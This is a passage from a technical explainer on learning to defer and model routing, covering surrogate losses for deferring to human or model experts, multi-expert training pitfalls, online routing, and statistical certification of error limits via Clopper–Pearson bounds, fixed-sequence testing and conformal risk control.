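$$L(h, r) = P\bigl(h(x) \neq y,\ r(x) = 0\bigr) + P\bigl(m \neq y,\ r(x) = 1\bigr).$$

The best rule for this loss is to defer to the expert when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most likely class.

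Neural networks learn by following a gradient, which measures how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly. This loss counts errors, and a slight change to a parameter usually doesn't change any answer or deferral, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for improvement. Researchers instead minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function designed so that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original loss.

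Mozannar and Sontag treat deferral as one more class. The network produces a score $g_k$ for each class and a score $g_\perp$ for deferring, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares that sum to one:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}.$$

Here $j$ runs over all the classes and the deferral option. The surrogate loss on one example is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\log q_y - \mathbf{1}[m = y]\,\log q_\perp.$$

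The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, which falls as the share given to the correct class rises. The second term applies only if the expert was right, and it falls as the share given to deferring rises.

To see why this works, write $a(x)$ for the expert's chance of being right on input $x$. The average loss at $x$ is

$$-\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\log q_y - a(x)\,\log q_\perp.$$

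A sum of this form is smallest when the shares are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms. The class probabilities sum to 1, so the best shares are

$$q_y = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{1 + a(x)}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{a(x)}{1 + a(x)}.$$

Say there are two classes with probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The shares are 39% and 17% for the two classes and 44% for deferring, so the system defers to the expert. If the expert were right only 60% of the time, the first class would have the largest share and the classifier would answer.

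If training has reached the minimum, the expert's chance of being right equals $q_\perp / (1 - q_\perp)$, where $q_\perp$ is the share the network gives to deferral. An imperfectly trained network can give deferral a share of 60%, which would imply that the expert is right 150% of the time. The share then can't be used to check whether the expert meets a required accuracy.

Mozannar and Sontag's experiments are dated, but they show where joint training helped. One used a standard set of small pictures in ten classes and a simulated expert who was perfect on five classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training pictures, the jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time. A system that trained the classifier and a model of the expert separately, then compared their confidence, was right 62.3% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the difference partly to the joint system needing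 only one trained network.

Another experiment simulated a typical human annotator by drawing from real people's labels. A version of the method that also predicted missing expert labels raised accuracy from 95.1% to 96.3%, but it sent 48% of the pictures to the annotator, compared with 21% for the separately trained system. The loss includes no penalty for using the expert's time unless the designer adds one.

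Routing can also treat groups more unequally than either the model or the person would alone. In a test of offensive-tweet detection, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were flagged in African-American English and in other English. The gap in rates was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the simulated expert, but 0.449 when a router chose between them by confidence.

### What consistency promises

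Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate loss is *consistent*, meaning that as it approaches its lowest possible value, the system's error rate also approaches its lowest possible value. Both minimums are taken over all functions, including those that the chosen network can't represent. Getting arbitrarily close to them requires unlimited data, a flexible enough model and training that finds the minimum.

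Consistency therefore guarantees only that a method approaches the best achievable error rate in the limit. It does not bound the errors of a deployed system, and the best achievable rate may itself be high. If neither the classifier nor the expert can be right on more than 80% of inputs of a certain kind, a consistent method will still get at least 20% of them wrong.

Consistency can matter little with a simple model, as one of Mozannar and Sontag's own experiments shows. They multiplied the first term of the loss by a factor $\alpha$ on examples that the expert got right. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the consistent loss, while $\alpha = 0$ trains the classifier only on the expert's mistakes. With simulated groups and linear classifiers, $\alpha = 0$ beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, while $\alpha = 1$ only matched separate training.

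Yet the loss with $\alpha = 0$ is not consistent. Suppose the classifier could be right 90% of the time, the expert is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The correct class then has a weight of only $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ against 0.60 for deferring, so the system defers to the expert even though the classifier could be more accurate. This loss still performed better because the classifier was too simple to learn both groups, and consistency assumes a classifier that can.

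Later work uses stronger properties that account for the chosen set of functions, $\mathcal{H}$. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes two. A surrogate is *realizable $\mathcal{H}$-consistent* if minimising it finds an error-free system whenever some function in $\mathcal{H}$ gives one. Mozannar and Sontag's loss lacks this property. An *$\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound* limits how far the error rate can be from the best achievable, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own best value, with corrections for the limits of $\mathcal{H}$.

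Neither property implies the other in learning to defer, but the 2024 paper constructs losses that have both. The first property doesn't cover tasks on which some error is unavoidable. The second applies before the limit is reached, but it depends on a quantity that nobody can observe in practice, because the best value of the surrogate loss is unknown.

### Several experts

With several experts, the system should answer by itself if its most likely class is at least as likely to be correct as the best expert. Otherwise, it should defer to that expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) study two ways to learn this rule. *Single-stage* methods train the classifier and the router together. *Two-stage* methods start with models that are already trained and train only the router, as people usually do when routing between commercial language models.

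For two finished models, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be 1 if the corresponding model is wrong and 0 if it is right. The router gives them scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ and picks the higher. One of the surrogates that Mao and colleagues analyse is

$$c_1 \log\bigl(1 + e^{r_1 - r_2}\bigr) + c_2 \log\bigl(1 + e^{r_2 - r_1}\bigr).$$

If only model 1 is wrong, the first term remains, and it shrinks as $r_2$ rises above $r_1$. If both models are right, the loss is zero and the router learns nothing from the example. If both are wrong, the loss is smallest when the scores are equal. So the router learns which model to prefer only from examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

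For three or more finished models, the guarantees assume that at most one of them is right on any input. This assumption may fit narrow specialists with separate subjects, but not general language models, which often all get the same easy questions right.

Mao and colleagues tested their losses on four image datasets. Their two-stage loss raised accuracy 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points above that of an earlier loss. Their single-stage loss also changed accuracy only slightly, but it shifted work between the classifier and the experts. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 95.8% and 95.9% for two earlier losses. The classifier answered only 27% of inputs itself, compared with 79% and 65% under the earlier losses. Someone choosing between these losses on accuracy alone could more than double the experts' workload without noticing.

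### Why adding experts can make a system worse

The simplest extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss to several experts adds a logarithmic term for each expert who was right. *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) shows that the classifier then tends to underfit, meaning it learns its own task badly. With one expert, this happens only under additional assumptions, but with several, summing the experts' terms causes it.

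*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) explains the mechanism. The shares given to all classes and experts must sum to one, so each expert who is right adds to the downward pressure on the correct class's score. Suppose the most likely class has a probability of 90% and one expert is right 80% of the time. The best shares are 50% for the class and 44% for the expert. With ten identical copies of the expert, they are 10% for the class and 8.9% for each copy. The order is still correct, so the loss is still consistent. But the copies add no information, and they make training push much harder on examples that the experts already get right.

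*When More Experts Hurt* proposes a loss called PiCCE, which counts only one correct expert per example. Montreuil and colleagues object that PiCCE picks the correct expert with the highest current score and lowers the scores of all the others, so a small early lead can become permanent. They tested this on an artificial task with a rare specialist. On examples that the specialist and other experts both got right, the router trained with PiCCE never chose the specialist.

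Their alternative separates the two jobs. The classifier has its usual loss, and each of the $J$ experts has its own yes-or-no predictor:

$$-\log p_y - \frac{\lambda}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Bigl(t_j \log u_j + (1 - t_j)\log(1 - u_j)\Bigr).$$

Here $p_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct class, $u_j$ is the predicted chance that expert $j$ is right, $t_j$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part. The system compares the largest class probability with the largest $u_j$. Routers for language models use the same kind of success predictors.

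Montreuil and colleagues tested the methods on the ten-class pictures with simulated experts whose knowledge overlapped heavily. The table gives the accuracy of the whole system.

| Training method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate predictor for each expert | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier alone, no experts | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| One correct expert counted (PiCCE) | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
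| Every correct expert counted | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |

With 32 experts, the method that counts every correct expert did almost 20 points worse than a classifier with no help. However, the inventors of the winning method designed this test to expose the problem. With real people's labels, the methods were much closer, all scoring between 94.6% and 96.2%, while the classifier alone scored 89%.

With separate predictors, the classifier's part of the loss no longer depends on the experts, so the classifier can't concentrate on inputs that the experts get wrong. This drawback was Mozannar and Sontag's reason for joint training, and it matters most when the classifier is too small to learn the whole task.

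Montreuil and colleagues also prove that if their surrogate loss is within $\varepsilon$ of its lowest possible value and $\lambda$ is at least $J$, the system's error rate is within $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of the best possible. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, this bound still allows up to about 14 percentage points of avoidable error.

### Choosing what the expert gets to see

An expert's accuracy can depend on the information that comes with the input. A language model checking a factual claim may do much better with a relevant passage, and a fraud detector may need extra details about the transaction. This information costs money, and it may help one expert more than another.

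*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) has the router choose an expert and a source of information for that expert together, before seeing what the source contains. For each expert, the best rule finds the source, or no source, that gives the lowest expected error plus fee. It then chooses the expert with the lowest total, who may be one it would have passed over without the extra information.

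Training such a router by multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source of advice can make it pick the wrong expert, even with perfect knowledge of the costs. Suppose expert A costs 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while expert B costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is A without advice. With exponential losses, however, this method scores each expert by $2\sqrt{uv}$, where $u$ and $v$ are the expert's two costs, and picks the lowest score. The router picks B, which scores 0.40, because A's high cost with advice raises A's score to 0.60, even though nobody would use A with advice.

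Scoring every pair of expert and source separately avoids this error, but it needs data on every pair, and buying all the sources for every training example may cost too much. If the designer buys one source in four at random, each purchased example has to count four times to make up for the missing ones, which adds noise.

Montreuil and colleagues reduce the noise by using one expert without advice as a reference, since its errors are known for every labelled example. They estimate how often a pair errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong, then combine the two. If the reference is wrong 20% of the time, and the pair errs 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when it is wrong, the pair's error rate is

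$$0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.20.$$

In a simulation where the reference's errors were informative about the pair's errors, this cut the variance of the estimate by 47.5%. The improvement on real tasks was much smaller. On a fact-checking task with three language models and four ways of retrieving passages, error plus fees came to 0.576 at one fee level, compared with 0.584 for scoring the pairs directly. Both figures come from development data that the researchers also used to choose settings, so they may be somewhat optimistic.

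### Experts who come and go

The methods above assume a fixed set of experts and a record of what each would have answered. A working system may have neither, because people go off shift, companies replace models, and the system usually gets feedback only on whether the answer it used was right.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a router that keeps learning under these conditions. In each round it receives an input and a list of available experts, then either answers or defers. It finds out whether that choice was right and updates its scores, leaving out absent experts. Because it learns nothing about the options it didn't choose, it must sometimes choose an option at random. In the basic version, the chance of a random choice in round $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, capped at one half. That is 10% in round 1,000 and 1% in round 1,000,000.

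They measure success by *regret*, the difference between the router's total cost and that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. Their bound on expected regret grows in proportion to $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, so the bound on average regret per round shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$. Halving the average bound takes eight times as many rounds. The proof assumes that the scoring functions are linear and can reach the lowest possible surrogate loss in every round.

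Dang and colleagues also prove a faster rate, $\sqrt{T}$, but only under a condition that makes asking an expert hardly ever worthwhile. They give each class a score equal to its probability and each expert a score equal to one minus its expected cost. In every round, one option must hold nearly all of the total score (99% when $T$ is 10,000). The class scores already add up to 1, so this is possible only if the experts' scores are close to zero, which means their expected costs are close to one.

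The router was tested on 100,000 news articles in four categories, with three simulated experts whose availability and knowledge changed over time. It sent different shares of the articles to different experts, and the experts it chose were usually right. The test used a different update rule from the one in the proofs, so the regret bounds don't cover it. The router sometimes picks at random from the experts and its own possible answers. This does little harm when the task is sorting news, but in medicine a 1% rate of random picks would mean knowingly giving one patient in a hundred a randomly chosen expert or diagnosis.

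## Certifying one model's region from a finite sample

The rules for choosing between models aim to minimize average cost, and none of them caps a model's error rate inside its trusted region. A designer who needs a cap has to establish it from a limited number of labelled examples. To do this, the designer works out how high the true selective risk could be, given the observed errors, and sets the threshold so that even this pessimistic estimate stays below the limit.

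### The exact bound for one threshold

Suppose the designer fixes a threshold in advance. The model then answers $n$ of the calibration examples and gets $k$ of them wrong. If the examples are independent draws from the same source as future inputs, $k$ follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a biased coin. The bias of the coin is the true selective risk $R$. The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which dates from 1934, is the highest error rate that could still plausibly produce so few errors:

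$$R^+ = \max\{R : P(\text{Bin}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, such as 5% for 95% confidence. If the true rate were above $R^+$, the chance of a record at least as good as the observed one would be below $\delta$. The bound therefore falls below the true rate in at most a fraction $\delta$ of samples, however bad the model is and however badly calibrated its scores are.

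When the model makes no errors, the upper bound $R$ on its error rate solves $(1 - R)^n = \delta$. For 300 answers and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.99%, so 300 right answers in a row show only that the error rate is below about 1%. At 90% confidence, the same record gives 0.76%. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026) use this figure in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* to show how strict a limit their calibration set can support. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 answers without an error, and each error increases the number of answers needed. The table shows how many answered examples a designer needs at 95% confidence.

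| Error limit | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 | about 7,800 |

Model A in the opening example got 12 of its 600 answers wrong. Its observed error rate was 2%, but the 95% bound is 3.2%. To certify A at 2%, the designer would have to raise its threshold or collect more examples.

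These are counts of answered examples. If a model answers only one input in ten, collecting 3,000 answers takes about 30,000 inputs, but people need to label only the 3,000 it answers if the threshold is fixed in advance.

### Why searching for a threshold breaks the bound

Designers want the lowest threshold that meets the limit, because it gives the highest coverage. They rarely know it in advance, and the obvious way to find it is to try many thresholds on the calibration set. But under the bound, each threshold can still pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does grows with the number tried.

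Suppose the limit is 5% and a model's true error rate is just above 5% at every threshold, so none should pass. The designer tries four thresholds, at which the model answers 59, 93, 124 and 153 of the calibration examples. According to the table, these thresholds pass with at most 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors respectively. Each threshold alone would wrongly pass slightly less than 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the four passes is 10.6%. A designer who keeps the lowest passing threshold will therefore certify an unsafe region about twice as often as the stated confidence allows, and trying more thresholds raises that rate further.

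*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search as multiple hypothesis testing. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the region is unsafe. The designer computes a p-value, which for simple error counts is the chance of seeing this few errors or fewer if the true error rate were exactly at the limit. If the p-value is small enough, the designer rejects the hypothesis and certifies the threshold. The whole procedure must keep the chance of certifying even one unsafe threshold below $\delta$. The designer can then choose any certified threshold, even if the choice is based on the same data.

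The simplest such procedure is the Bonferroni correction, which divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. It is valid but needs more data than necessary, because it ignores that neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same examples. With 50 thresholds and 95% confidence overall, each test has to run at a significance level of 0.1%, so certifying an error limit of 1% takes 688 answers without an error instead of 299.

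*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this problem. The designer starts with the strictest threshold and tests it at the full $\delta$. If it passes, the designer loosens it by one step and tests again, stopping at the first failure and keeping the last threshold that passed. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains why this needs no correction. An unsafe threshold can be certified only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$. In the example, this happens only if the threshold with 59 answers passes, which has a 4.8% chance.

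The designer has to fix the order before looking at the calibration data, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Any order is valid, but a bad one reduces coverage. A common mistake is to start with too strict a threshold. With a limit of 5%, a threshold at which the model answers only 40 examples can't pass even if every answer is correct, so the search ends at once and the model answers nothing. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points, each with its share of $\delta$, when nobody knows which thresholds look promising.

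The designer can also set the threshold on one set of examples and check it on another, as described earlier. This works because the designer then applies the Clopper–Pearson bound only once. It is easier to get right, but it leaves fewer examples for the bound.

### A test with a thousand repetitions

A guarantee of this kind concerns how often the procedure succeeds, so testing it takes many calibration sets. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) ran such a test in *Trust or Escalate*. Their system used three models, all now outdated, to judge which of two summaries people would prefer. It tried Mistral-7B first, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, stopping when one was confident enough to give a verdict. If none was, the system abstained.

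To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues showed the model five past choices by each of five human annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each verdict. They set the thresholds by fixed-sequence testing on 500 labelled pairs. Their target was 90% agreement with the human majority, and they divided a $\delta$ of 10% equally among the three models. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data and counted how often agreement on the test pairs reached 90%.

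| Method | Coverage | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 answers when its confidence is at least 90% | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Three models, same 90% cut-off | 64.6% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, lowest threshold with under 10% observed disagreement | 5.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-3.5, same rule | 9.4% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4, same rule | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Three models, fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% |

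The comparison with GPT-4 in the second-to-last row is the most instructive. GPT-4's threshold came from the same kind of data but made no allowance for chance variation in the sample. It missed the target in about half of the runs, as we should expect when a threshold is placed exactly where the observed error rate meets the limit. Fixed-sequence testing met the target about as often as it should have, with coverage only two points lower. The two systems also differ in other ways, since one of them uses three models.

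On a second dataset, of chatbot answers, the target was 85%. Fixed-sequence testing had a success rate of 91.0%, and the other methods had rates between 0% and 57.2%. Jung and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with a weaker model and lowered the target to 80%. The success rate stayed at about 90%, so the guarantee still held, but the weaker model had a smaller region, with coverage falling from 77.6% to 68.3%.

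### Certifying a pre-call router

Uddin and Bauer applied the Clopper–Pearson bound to their pre-call router, the logistic regression on text embeddings described earlier, which sends each question to either Mixtral-8x7B or GPT-4. A violation is a question sent to Mixtral that only GPT-4 would have got right, so questions that both get wrong don't count. The limit $\alpha$ applies to the share of violations among the questions sent to Mixtral.

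Before calibrating anything, a designer can check whether a limit is within reach. Let $\pi$ be the share of questions that are safe to send to Mixtral, $T$ the share of safe questions that the gate accepts, and $F$ the share of unsafe ones that it accepts. The violation rate is then

$$V = \frac{(1-\pi)F}{(1-\pi)F + \pi T},$$

and $V \le \alpha$ is equivalent to

$$\frac{T}{F} \ge C, \qquad C = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\alpha}.$$

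The gate must accept safe questions at least $C$ times as readily as unsafe ones. If $C$ is 1 or less, the cheap model can take every question. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 64.6% of questions were safe and the limit was 30%, so $C$ was 1.28. On the MMLU exam questions, 78.4% were safe and the limit was 20%, so $C$ was 1.10. For an older coding model on MMLU, $C$ was 10.9.

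Those limits are generous, and tightening them raises $C$. For Mixtral on MMLU, $C$ rises to 5.2 at a limit of 5% and to 27 at 1%. The gate's AUC there was 0.68. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, it could send about 3% of questions to Mixtral under the 5% limit and almost none under the 1% limit, even with unlimited calibration data.

Uddin and Bauer used a $\delta$ of 10% and compared their threshold with one tuned on a validation set without any statistical margin.

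| Test set | Limit | Method | Sent to Mixtral | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 30% | Clopper–Pearson | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| GSM8K | 30% | Tuned without margin | 59.6% | 31.7% |
| MMLU | 20% | Clopper–Pearson | 90.3% | 19.1% |
| MMLU | 20% | Tuned without margin | 92.6% | 19.6% |

The calibrated router met both limits and cut costs by 35% on GSM8K and 87% on MMLU. But these figures come from a single split of the data, so they can't show how often the procedure succeeds.

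Uddin and Bauer also search for the threshold in a way that their bound does not cover. They try every score in the calibration set, up to about 1,100 for GSM8K and 2,100 for MMLU, and keep the lowest one whose bound is within the limit, but each bound is valid only for a single threshold. They defend the search by reporting that the observed violation rate almost never rose as the threshold got stricter, up to the one they selected. This doesn't solve the problem, because the true error rate never rises in the example with four thresholds either, and keeping the lowest passing threshold there still fails 10.6% of the time instead of 5%.

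They mention a stricter search that starts at the highest threshold and works down, and refer to the companion paper by Uddin, Khider and Bauer for it. The main algorithm in that paper, however, also runs from loose thresholds to strict ones. Uddin and colleagues call this fixed-sequence testing and conclude that it needs no correction, but fixed-sequence testing ends at the first failure, whereas their search continues past failures until a threshold passes. Statistical terminology may have contributed to the mix-up. Angelopoulos and colleagues write that the search must "stop upon the first acceptance", meaning acceptance of the hypothesis that a threshold is unsafe.

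The test questions provide a partial check because they weren't used to choose the threshold. The 90% Clopper–Pearson bound computed from the rounded test results is about 31% for GSM8K and just over 20% for MMLU. Both are slightly above the limits, so the results are consistent with the guarantee but don't establish it. The procedure can be repaired with the same data and the same bound by searching a preset list of thresholds from strict to loose. This might well reduce coverage, particularly on GSM8K, where the gate barely separates safe questions from unsafe ones.

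In the companion paper's tests on tables of numerical data, recalibrating the gate cut its expected calibration error from 0.18 to 0.06 but changed coverage by at most 2.5 percentage points.

### Two thresholds at once

A statistically valid search for thresholds quickly becomes more demanding when a system has more than one. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) presents a language model judge that decides whether an answer to a factual question is correct. It first judges from memory and gives its verdict if its uncertainty is below one threshold. Otherwise it searches the web, reads the top three results and judges again, with a second threshold. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains and flags the case for a person.

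For any fixed pair of thresholds, the Clopper–Pearson bound applies without modification, because each case that gets a verdict is judged either rightly or wrongly and the designer only has to count the errors among all the verdicts together. With Qwen3-8B as the judge and a limit of 20%, adding the web search raised coverage on one set of questions, NQ-Open, from 7% with memory alone to 82%. Asking the judge to check its own verdict without new evidence hardly helped, giving 7% coverage on another set, HotpotQA, compared with 74% with the search.

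However, Badshah and colleagues chose the pair with the highest coverage among those that passed, and 1,000 calibration examples can give up to a million pairs. They acknowledge that the bound doesn't cover this choice, and also report results with a Bonferroni correction for every pair. The table shows coverage at the 20% limit.

| Question set | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
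| PopQA | 100% | 100% |
| TriviaQA | 100% | 93% |
| HotpotQA | 74% | 30% |
| NQ-Open | 82% | 5% |

They use the uncorrected choice for their main results, arguing that the error rate stayed below the limit in practice. But they report the average error rate over 100 splits, not the share of splits that exceeded the limit. At the 20% limit, the average was typically about 18%, with a standard deviation of one to two points. If the error rates follow a bell curve across splits, between 2% and 16% of splits exceeded the limit. The guarantee allows up to 5% to exceed it, so these figures don't show whether the guarantee held.

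The drop from 82% to 5% probably far overstates the loss from a valid search, as Badshah and colleagues also argue, because neighbouring pairs accept nearly the same cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe how to exploit this overlap by using part of the data to choose a path through the pairs, then running fixed-sequence testing along that path on the rest.

The guarantee also depends on the quality of the labels. Here, another language model labeled each answer by whether it matched the reference. With a larger judge and a 15% limit, coverage on NQ-Open was 56% using those labels, but zero when the labels required an exact match in wording.

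### Conformal prediction and guarantees on average

*Conformal prediction* is a separate family of methods that needs fewer examples but offers a weaker guarantee. It returns a set of possible answers instead of one, and limits how often the set misses the right answer. Suppose a designer has 99 calibration examples and scores each by how poorly the right answer fits the model's output. If these examples and a new one are exchangeable, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. If the system includes every answer whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99, the set will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time.

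A router could answer when the set contains a single answer and defer otherwise. Uddin and Bauer point out that an earlier router that used set size this way had a guarantee over all inputs, not over the ones it routed. For example, if half of all inputs get a single answer and every miss falls among them, a 10% miss rate overall is a 20% error rate among the inputs answered.

*Conformal risk control* extends the idea to other losses. Let the loss be 1 if the model answers an input and is wrong, and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the model's error contribution. The designer picks the lowest threshold at which

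$$\frac{k + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n$ now counts all the calibration inputs, answered or not, and $k$ the wrong answers among them. The expected loss on the next input is then at most $\alpha$.

In their proof, Hao and colleagues first suppose that the threshold is chosen with the new input included among the labelled ones. All $n+1$ inputs then play the same role, so the new one's expected loss equals the average loss, which is at most $\alpha$. The actual rule can't use the new input's label, so it adds 1 to the error count, as if the model had got that input wrong. The resulting threshold is at least as strict as the supposed one, and a stricter threshold can only remove errors, so the expected loss is also at most $\alpha$.

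Selective risk does not fit this scheme directly because it is a ratio whose denominator shrinks as the threshold rises. A designer can control the error contribution instead, but at low coverage the selective risk is much higher than the error contribution. If a model answers 30% of inputs, an error contribution of 5% is a selective risk of almost 17%.

### What each guarantee means for one deployment

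The two guarantees differ in what they average over. The bounds used by Jung and colleagues limit the chance that calibration produces a bad threshold:

$$P\bigl(R(\hat\lambda) \le \alpha\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $\hat\lambda$ is the chosen threshold and the probability is over possible calibration sets. Conformal risk control averages over calibration sets as well as new inputs, so a good threshold in one deployment can make up for a bad one in another.

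With 199 calibration inputs and a 5% limit on the error contribution, conformal risk control permits nine errors, because it adds one error and one input to the count, and $10/200$ is 5%. If the model would exceed the limit by answering everything, and no two scores tie, the true error contribution will be above 5% in about 46% of deployments and above 7.8% in one in twenty. With 1,999 inputs, it would still be above 5% in about 49% of deployments, but above 5.8% in only one in twenty. More data brings the error contribution closer to the limit but doesn't make it more likely to be below it. Ensuring with 95% confidence that a given deployment stays within the limit would permit only four errors in the 199 inputs.

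The average guarantee suits someone who runs many separately calibrated systems and cares about the total number of errors. A hospital that calibrates one system once will usually want the high-probability guarantee.

At 95% confidence, up to one calibration in twenty can fail, and the calibration data can't be used to tell which ones. The error limit applies to the region as a whole, so a particular group of inputs, such as a single MMLU subject in Uddin and Bauer's example, can have a much higher error rate. The error rate in a particular batch can also exceed the limit on the true rate. A model with a true error rate of exactly 5% will make more than five errors in 38% of batches of 100 answers.

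### Certifying a set of models

RACER, the method of Hao and colleagues, applies conformal risk control to the router's choice of models. It scores each candidate for the question, including the null model described earlier, selects every one that scores well enough, and combines their answers by voting. A miss is a question for which the selected set contains no model that answers correctly or, when no candidate can answer correctly, omits the null model.

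Hao and colleagues tested it with seven small open models on four benchmarks, using a target miss rate of 10% and 100 random splits per benchmark. The miss rates cluster around 10%, with some splits above and some below. This spread is expected from a guarantee about the average, but it would be a poor result for a guarantee meant to hold in nearly every deployment.

A low miss rate also doesn't imply a low error rate. The vote can go against the only model in the set that is right. The system also abstains only when the set contains no real model. If no real model can answer a question and the set holds the null model and one real model, this counts as a success in the calibration, but the user gets a wrong answer. On a Chinese exam benchmark, where the best miss targets were roughly 5% to 10%, only about half the final answers were right.

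Across the four benchmarks, RACER raised the best router's average accuracy from 60.9% to 62.1%, compared with 57.1% for the best single model. It also needed up to 58.6% fewer calls than calling all seven models. But someone who needs a limit on wrong answers would have to calibrate the final vote as well.

### When the fallback can be wrong

Conformal risk control assumes that a stricter threshold never adds an error. This holds if the model refuses the questions it doesn't answer and refusals count as harmless. It fails if those questions go to another model whose errors also count, because a stricter threshold may move a question from a model that would have answered it correctly to one that gets it wrong.

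Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026) study both situations in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*. In one experiment, on chest X-rays, the fallback was to order additional tests, which their scoring never counted as a serious mistake, so the guarantee on average holds exactly. With a 2% limit on serious mistakes, the system switched to additional tests in 6% of cases and cut the rate of serious mistakes from 4% to 2%.

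For a fallible fallback, they prove that the expected error rate exceeds the limit by at most a constant times $\log(n+1)/(n+1)$, once $n$ is large enough. The proof assumes that the first model's error rate is above the limit and the fallback's is below it. It also assumes that inputs with a higher predicted benefit from switching do benefit on average, by an amount that doesn't vanish too quickly as the prediction approaches zero. The constant depends on the data, so the result shows how fast the excess shrinks but doesn't give a designer a number to add to the limit.

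Joshi and colleagues tested this case on multiple-choice exam questions. Qwen3-4B answered first and could defer to Qwen3-32B in its slower reasoning mode, which erred on 23.4% of questions. With 5,000 calibration questions and error limits of 25%, 30% and 35%, the average error rate over 20 splits matched each limit to the nearest percentage point. The system deferred 78%, 48% and 25% of questions, respectively, while random deferral required 91%, 63% and 36% to reach the same error rates. They did not check whether these two models satisfy the conditions of their proof.

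## When separate guarantees combine into one

Each certificate in the previous section covers one model at one threshold, but the people who use a routed system care about its total errors. Limits on error contribution can be added together under any router. Limits on selective risk can be averaged if the designer tested each model on the inputs the router sends it. A selective risk measured on a model alone does not carry over to the same model behind a router.

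### Error contributions add

The error contributions $e_k$ add up to the share of all requests that the system gets wrong, because at most one expert gives the final answer to each request. This holds however closely the experts' errors are related. But it requires a single expert to be responsible for each answer, which isn't the case when models take turns within one task.

A designer can limit each $e_k$ without knowing anything about the router, by testing the model alone on ordinary traffic and counting how often it accepts an input and gets it wrong. Inside the system, the input must also reach the model, and

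$$P(\text{reaches } k,\ k \text{ accepts},\ k \text{ is wrong}) \le P(k \text{ accepts},\ k \text{ is wrong}),$$

because routing can only remove cases from the event on the right. If each model's standalone contribution is at most $\alpha_k$, the system's is at most $\sum_k \alpha_k$. If each limit comes with a failure probability $\delta_k$, the total can exceed its limit only when at least one of the certificates has failed, which happens with probability at most $\sum_k \delta_k$. Limits that hold on average, like those of conformal risk control, add in the same way.

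In the example with 1,000 requests, model A answers 600 and gets 12 wrong, then passes 400 to model B, which answers 300 and gets 15 wrong. Suppose that B, run alone on all 1,000, would accept 880 and get 17 wrong, a standalone contribution of 1.7 percentage points. Adding A's 1.2 gives a limit of 2.9 points on the two models' combined error, and their actual total is 2.7. The person's errors, 0.4 points, must be estimated separately.

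The limit holds only if B behaves in the system as it did in the test. If the system shows B the draft that A rejected, B may accept and wrongly answer some inputs that it handled correctly alone. The sum can also be far higher than the system's actual error rate. Ten models that each contribute one percentage point have a combined limit of ten points, but if they all err on the same requests, the system errs on at most 1% of requests, because each request gets only one answer.

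### Selective risks average on the right traffic

Now let $c_k$ and $r_k$ be the coverage and selective risk of expert $k$ inside the system. The system's selective risk is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k c_k r_k}{\sum_k c_k}.$$

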